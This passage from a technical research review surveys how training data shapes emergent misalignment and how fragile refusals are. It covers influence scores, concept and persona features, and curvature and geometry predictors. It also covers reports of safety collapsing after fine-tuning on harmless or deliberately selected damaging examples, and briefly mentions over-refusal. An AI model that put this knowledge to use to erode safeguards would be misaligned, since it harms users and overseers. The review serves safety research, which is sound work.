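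WildGuard, a content classifier, was worse than influence scores at finding the examples with the most effect on misalignment. Removing the advice it rated most harmful did not noticeably change the misalignment rate. In another test, half of the advice was good, and WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment slightly more, so a method that is better at identifying bad examples is evidently not always better at finding the ones with the most effect.

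An example's loss and length barely predicted its influence. Several difficulty scores are based on loss, so they probably would not have found the influential examples either. A judge model's ratings predicted influence somewhat better, since influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident. One of the most influential examples tells a paralegal who wants to work in software to get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

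The influence rankings carried over only partly to other models. For advice about cars, rank correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between random seeds of one model. For career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative.

SafeTulu seems to contradict this, since scores from one small Qwen model helped Llama and OLMo too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between harmless data and unsafe answers is more general than the link between insecure code and unrelated harm. Their test was also easier to pass, because they compared the Qwen scores only with other filters and not with each model's own scores.

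### Concepts in place of single answers

Data attribution works poorly on a single answer, partly because the answer contains much besides the behavior of interest. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice, along with remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions linked the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

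Concept Influence targets the concept instead. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is the direction for "evil", the target is the dot product

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

and the rest of the influence calculation stays the same. For the revenge question, the top groups then concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The change improved the selection of harmful examples in retraining tests, but it did not save time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The savings come from two simpler methods that Kowal and colleagues derive as approximations. For a training prompt $x$ with response $y$, and the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt, they are

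$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big(a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big) \qquad \text{vector filter} = v \cdot a(x,y)$$

The first method, which took 142 seconds, measures how much more of the concept the training response contains than the model would have produced anyway. The second, which took 57 seconds, leaves out this comparison. Neither needs gradients or a fine-tuned model, so a developer can apply both before training. They were less reliable when the harmful data didn't resemble the behavior, as with wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

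Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter was the simplest method and did best here, although the full data had done little harm to begin with.

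Concepts can also connect misalignment to much earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable themes. They looked for features that became stronger after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Artificially strengthening one such feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

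They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on human-written documents from this ranking, edited into question-and-answer form, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes raised the rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%. So both the theme and the form of the text mattered, and a document can strongly activate a feature without teaching the behavior. The researchers did not have the models' pretraining data, so the documents show only what kind of text might have shaped the features.

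### Tracing refusals to the examples that teach them

To learn which safety behaviors are shallow, a researcher would want to trace refusals back to examples in the safety training data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They ranked fine-tuning examples for OLMo2-7B by their estimated influence on refusal and selected 2.5% of the data from the top of the ranking, the bottom or at random. They then changed the selected examples in one of four ways and retrained the model. The table shows average safety scores across five benchmarks of harmful prompts, where 100 would be perfectly safe. Without any changes to the data, the average was 80.5.

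| Change to the selected examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Given double weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Responses rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

On all five benchmarks, deleting the examples ranked as most responsible for teaching refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. It should have done more damage if refusal had depended mainly on those examples. The influence estimates may be poor, or thousands of other examples may have taught the same refusals, so that the model could do without any particular 2.5%. For the same reason, a memorization score can be close to zero when a model learns a stock refusal from many examples together.

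Rewriting examples had much larger effects. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the safety score by 26 points, and rewriting top-ranked ones lowered it by 35. The ranking therefore identified examples where rewriting had more effect, but most of the loss did not depend on the ranking. Rewriting top-ranked responses as refusals improved safety but halved the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound alarming. Luo and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal. But the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to comply, so the score may reflect more than one kind of error.

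In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove other behaviors that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out the examples that attribution methods identified also often had very little effect. These are habits of style and opinion rather than refusals, but they too are probably spread across many examples. SafeTulu may have succeeded partly because it removed eight times the share of the data that Luo and colleagues did.

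Habibi and colleagues used their simulated training steps to see what else a refusal example teaches. A step on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and an internal feature for violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups. A step on a refusal to answer a crude question about anatomy mainly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information. An example like that could teach a model to refuse based on a surface cue.

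The team used this information to clean its set of 200 training pairs. A judge model then checked each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Accuracy was 79.5% after training on all the pairs, 80.0% after an automatic filter removed some, and 84.0% after people reviewed the flagged pairs and decided which to drop. The improvement from human review over training on all the pairs was nine prompts. This result comes from a single training run, and the team did not compare it with removing random pairs. The original model scored 85.0%, but it refused only 74% of the harmful prompts, while the model trained on the human-reviewed set refused 96%.

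Neither team fine-tuned its models again on other data, so neither can say which refusals would have lasted. Luo and colleagues do report one result about persistence, from experiments on abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They rewrote selected responses as abstentions and tested the models throughout training. Abstention often rose sharply and then gradually faded with top-ranked examples, while with bottom-ranked examples it often rose more slowly but kept rising. The pattern did not hold in every one of the four models they tested. Still, it suggests that attribution scores could be related to durability, and researchers could repeat the experiment with refusals and a later round of fine-tuning.

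### From damage to shallowness

Finding data that damages safety is a different problem from finding shallow safety behaviors, but the two can use the same measurements. Suppose a researcher estimates how much each later training example weakens each kind of refusal. The invented numbers below show the reduction in the refusal's margin, which is its log-probability minus that of a harmful answer.

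| | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Word problem | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recipe | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total for the behavior** | 2 | 9 | 1 | |
| Margin before | 1 | 12 | 3 | |
| Margin after | −1 | 3 | 2 | |

Reddy and colleagues in effect add up each row to decide which examples to remove, and here their method would remove the coding task first. Adding up each column shows which behavior the later data pushes against hardest. SafeRLHF labels its responses by type of harm, so the same gradients could be used to compute column totals for real categories. Reddy and colleagues propose using the labels to filter data for one kind of harm, but do not use them to compare how vulnerable different refusals are.

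The column totals alone would not identify the shallow behavior. In this example, fraud refusals weaken the most but persist, while weapons refusals disappear after a small loss because they started with so little margin. A behavior can weaken a lot because the later data happens to oppose it, or because safety training left it weak. Attribution to later data can estimate how much that data weakens a behavior, but the starting margin has to be measured at the end of safety training, possibly with a difficulty score. The two kinds of record could therefore be more useful together than alone.

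Estimates of how later training data pushes on a refusal may be too crude for single refusals. In Jin and Ren's study, gradient similarity hardly predicted which documents a language model would forget after a particular task. Reddy and colleagues got a useful result by removing nearly 200,000 examples at once, which lets many errors cancel out. A first test should therefore compare whole categories of refusal. It should also use a model whose safety training is on record, so that the researcher knows the margins before training on the later data.

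## Other predictors of fragility, and whether example scores add to them

Example scores are worth recording only if they predict something that measurements of the finished model don't. Anyone with the weights can measure the curvature of the model's loss or how well its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They can also train a copy a little further and see which behaviors it loses.

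### Loss curvature

Let $L$ be the average loss on the examples of one safety behavior, $\theta$ the weights at the end of safety training, and $\Delta$ the change that later training makes to them. For a small change,

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. If safety training has converged, $g$ is close to zero and only the last term matters. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, written $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, so

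$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Forgetting therefore depends on how far later training moves the weights and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a model with two weights, if the loss has curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, changing the first weight by 1 raises the loss by 2, and changing the second by 1 raises it by 0.5. The bound is 2 in both cases because it uses the larger curvature.

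Ung and colleagues, who found that safety tasks usually lost more accuracy than capability tasks, estimated the curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ for each of their six tasks from 50 training examples. A linear fit between curvature and average later forgetting had an R-squared of 0.85. But the fit depends largely on two tasks, BBQ and ToxiGen, which had much higher curvature than the other four and the largest average losses, at 34.6 and 16.3 points compared with 5.6 or less. Curvature also can't explain why the loss on ToxiGen varied so much with the later task, since ToxiGen's curvature was the same before each one.

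Experiments that changed the curvature provide stronger evidence. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models with a method that favors weights where the loss stays low after small changes. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. In a billion-parameter model, using the method only late in pretraining reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three later datasets but did not help on a fourth, a music dataset.

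These experiments measured general abilities rather than refusals. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, and the error grew with the learning rate of the later training. Curvature is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a forecast.

### Updates that start out harmless

If refusals depend on only a few directions among billions of weights, an unrelated update should mostly miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can miss these directions at first and still reach them later. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

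$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g_{\text{ft}} + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H_{\text{ft}}\,g_{\text{ft}}$$

where $g_{\text{ft}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. If the gradient has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does nothing to refusals. The second term can still affect them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows with $t^2$. Since the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, it grows with $t^4$.

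For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. The safety loss is $50b^2$ and the fine-tuning loss is $-a - 0.1ab$. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training moves only $a$. But the gradient for $b$ is $-0.1a$, so $b$ starts to move once $a$ is above zero. After one unit of time, $b$ is about 0.05 and the safety loss is about 0.125. After two units, $b$ is about 0.2 and the safety loss is about 2, or 16 times as high.

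Springer and colleagues have not established this fourth-power law for real models. Their proof includes an error term that may grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Their experiments did not measure how the safety loss grew over time, but the main argument doesn't depend on the exact power.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slow decline in safety followed by a collapse when Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. The model's safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest in a direction linked to harmful behavior. The score then dropped below 1, even though that movement had slowed. Curvature could explain this pattern, but so could a simple threshold, since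 a model may keep refusing until a harmful answer becomes more likely than the refusal.

By this argument, any score computed from one gradient at one moment can miss later harm. Even if the gradients of a refusal and a later training example have a dot product near zero, the example may still do harm a thousand steps later. This would fit the result of Guo and colleagues, whose models became unsafe even after training on the examples that conflicted least with safety.

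Averaging gradients over the checkpoints of safety training, as in TracIn, doesn't solve the problem, because those checkpoints show how the model learned to refuse, not how later training will change it. Learning speed doesn't use gradients, but it doesn't measure the effect of later training either.

Springer and colleagues also propose an overlap score that uses the whole weight change instead of the first gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient for one of $n$ safe answers, the score is, apart from a compression step,

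$$\text{OS} = \Delta^\top F \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i^\top \Delta)^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the safety loss when the model fits its examples well. After full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was higher for most of the damaging datasets than for the harmless ones. It missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their effect on safety, and it showed no clear relation to harm when the models were fine-tuned with LoRA. The score also requires $\Delta$, so researchers can compute it only after fine-tuning, when they can also test the model's refusals directly.

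### Activations and narrow answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, score a chat model before any fine-tuning by comparing its internal activations with those of its base model. They use 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matched length. In each layer, they find the direction along which the activations vary much more in the chat model than in the base model. Their geometric fragility score is

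$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |c_\ell|\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The quantity $d_\ell$ is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt along that direction, in standard deviations. The cosine $c_\ell$ compares the direction with the layer's refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. A layer therefore adds most to the score if it comes late in the network and separates the prompts along a direction that has little to do with the refusal direction. A higher score should mean more fragile refusals, but the researchers did not derive the formula from a theory of forgetting.

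They also tested whether altering activations along several directions weakened refusals. At least one direction had a clear effect in four of six models, but the direction used in the score had a clear effect in only one.

The evidence that the score predicts fragility is weak. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, five of them initially safe, with LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. After 200 examples, four of the five complied with every harmful request in the test. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, had the lowest fragility score of the five and complied with 68%, although it had complied with every request after 10 to 150 examples. If the score had no predictive value, Gemma would still have the lowest score one time in five. Since the other four models all reached 100%, the test can't show whether the score ranks them correctly.

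*DataShield* scores each training example by projecting its activations onto a compliance direction, which estimates how much the example will shift the model. However, this identifies risky examples in the later training data, not weak refusals.

The variety of a model's answers may be informative too. Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how one fine-tuning step changes the share of safe answers. One term, which they call the rebound force, pulls a safe model back toward unsafe behavior. In the simplest version, for a model that is almost always safe, the strength of this pull at a given position is

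$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among the safe answers. If every refusal opens with the same token, the sum is 1. If ten openings are equally likely, it is 0.1. Their experiments with more and less varied safety data agreed with the prediction. This measure is cheap, like the perplexity of refusals under the original model, and a developer could compute both separately for each behavior.

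### A warning signal from training order

A model that trains on task $A$ and then on task $B$ ends with different weights from one that trains on them in the opposite order. Take one step on each task with learning rate $\eta$. The step on $A$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes the gradient of $B$ by about $-\eta H_B g_A$. Doing the same calculation for the other order and subtracting gives

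$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two tasks. In November 2026, Kwapong tested whether its size during the first 20 of roughly 400 training steps on $B$ predicts how much of $A$ a network will forget. The method stores the gradient of $A$ and the 20 directions in which the loss on $A$ curves most, so it does not need the old data.

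Kwapong compared this signal with two others. One, the elastic weight consolidation penalty, adds up how far each weight has moved, with more emphasis on weights that mattered for the old task. The other is the change in the network's loss on the old data after the same few steps. The table gives rank correlations with later forgetting across three sets of image tasks that the networks had learned well.

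| Signal | Slow forgetting | Fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training-order signal | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| Elastic weight consolidation penalty | 0.33 to 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Retesting on the old data | 0.33 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The training-order signal did best when forgetting was slow (an average loss of about 1 point of accuracy). When forgetting was fast (average losses of 19 to 35 points), retesting was at least as good on every set of tasks. The collapse of refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, the case that matters most for safety, looks more like fast forgetting, so the signal may be least useful there.

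Kwapong did not test the signal on language models. The networks in the study had at most about 270,000 weights and were trained with plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with more complicated methods. The stored summary takes 22 numbers per weight, or 154 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) did test a related score on language models, but used it to choose the better order for two training datasets, not to predict forgetting. This score, too, was measured at the starting weights and became less informative as training went on. With one training step per dataset, it chose correctly about 98% of the time for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With 20 steps, its accuracy was 73% and 72% respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

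### The direct test

Fragility can be measured directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model briefly on harmless data and checking how much of each safety behavior survives. Any other predictor has to beat this baseline. The test needs no training log, base model or second derivatives. Guo and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough to reveal a collapse in safety. Sorting the test prompts by type of harm would show which behaviors had weakened most. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same kind of test with school arithmetic, film reviews and code. Attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after this training.

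An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model can't run the test, because it requires fine-tuning a copy. A developer who is still choosing safety data has no finished model to test. Even when the test is possible, it shows which behaviors weaken but not which safety examples to change.

It can also mislead if the trial differs from the later training. The table shows the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, that Springer and colleagues measured after fine-tuning with LoRA and after fine-tuning all the weights.

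| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to damage safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |

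Llama's refusals would have looked durable in a LoRA trial with the selected Alpaca examples, but fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples made the model much more harmful. The choice of dataset also matters. Among the three ordinary datasets, arithmetic did the most damage to Qwen but the least to Llama when all the weights were trained.

A trial can also be too short. In the Qwen3-8B run that Wang and colleagues tracked, a test at the end of the slow phase would have found only about a quarter of the eventual loss. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's results depended on both the amount of data and chance. It complied with no harmful requests after training on five examples and with all of them after ten. After 200 examples, its compliance rate ranged from 48% to 80% across three runs. A reliable direct test therefore needs several datasets, training lengths and random seeds,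 and it needs to use the same training method that customers will use. Four datasets with three seeds each already require 12 runs.

### Comparing the predictors

| Predictor | Access needed | Cost | Unit predicted | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed, forgetting events and difficulty scores | Log of safety training | Tests at many checkpoints | Example; behavior by averaging | Strong link for learning speed in image classifiers, modest link in Llama 2 | No test against later loss of refusals |
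| Attribution to later data | Weights and later dataset | A gradient for every later example | Behavior or whole model | AUC up to 0.865 for insecure code; safer models after Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of the data | Too crude for single refusals |
| Loss curvature | Weights and safety examples | Repeated gradient calculations on about 50 examples | Behavior | R-squared of 0.85 | Only six tasks; ignores the direction of later training |
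| Overlap score | Weights before and after fine-tuning | A full fine-tuning run plus gradients | Behavior | Separation of most harmful and harmless datasets in two models | Too late to be a forecast; no clear relation with LoRA |
| Activation geometry | Weights of the chat model and its base model | Activations for 1,000 prompts | Whole model | Lowest score for the most durable of five safe models | One main comparison |
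| Training-order signal | Weights, stored summary and later data | 22 stored numbers per weight; first steps of later training | Behavior | Rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.81 | Small image networks only; poor for fast forgetting |
| Direct test | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and a judge | One or more short fine-tuning runs | Behavior or whole model; example with repeated sampling | Direct measurement of the outcome | Results vary with data, length, method and seed |

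No published study has shown that example scores from safety training add information to other predictors of fragility. Combining predictors does not always help. On one set of fast-forgetting tasks, Kwapong found a correlation of 0.84 for the elastic weight consolidation penalty alone, but 0.71 when it was combined with the training-order signal. For single examples in language models, the best-supported predictor is Jin and Ren's record of what a model forgot in other fine-tuning runs, which comes from repeatedly testing for forgetting directly.

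Some example scores probably overlap with curvature. Averaging the squared gradient lengths over the $n$ examples of one behavior gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|g_i\|^2 = \text{Tr}(F)$$

where $\text{Tr}(F)$, the trace of the Fisher matrix, is the total curvature over all directions. The left side is also the behavior's average self-influence at the last checkpoint, apart from the learning rate. This score is therefore itself a measure of curvature, and a researcher can compute it from the finished weights and the safety examples without a training log. Learning speed and forgetting events are better candidates for adding something new, because two models with the same final weights could have learned their refusals in a different order.

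To test whether example scores add to the other predictors, a researcher could record each behavior's starting refusal rate, curvature, loss in a direct test on one dataset and average example score, then use them to predict retention after fine-tuning on a different dataset. The example score adds information if including it improves predictions for behaviors that the researcher left out when fitting the model. If its correlation with retention is 0.4 after accounting for the other three measurements, the study would need about 50 behaviors to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
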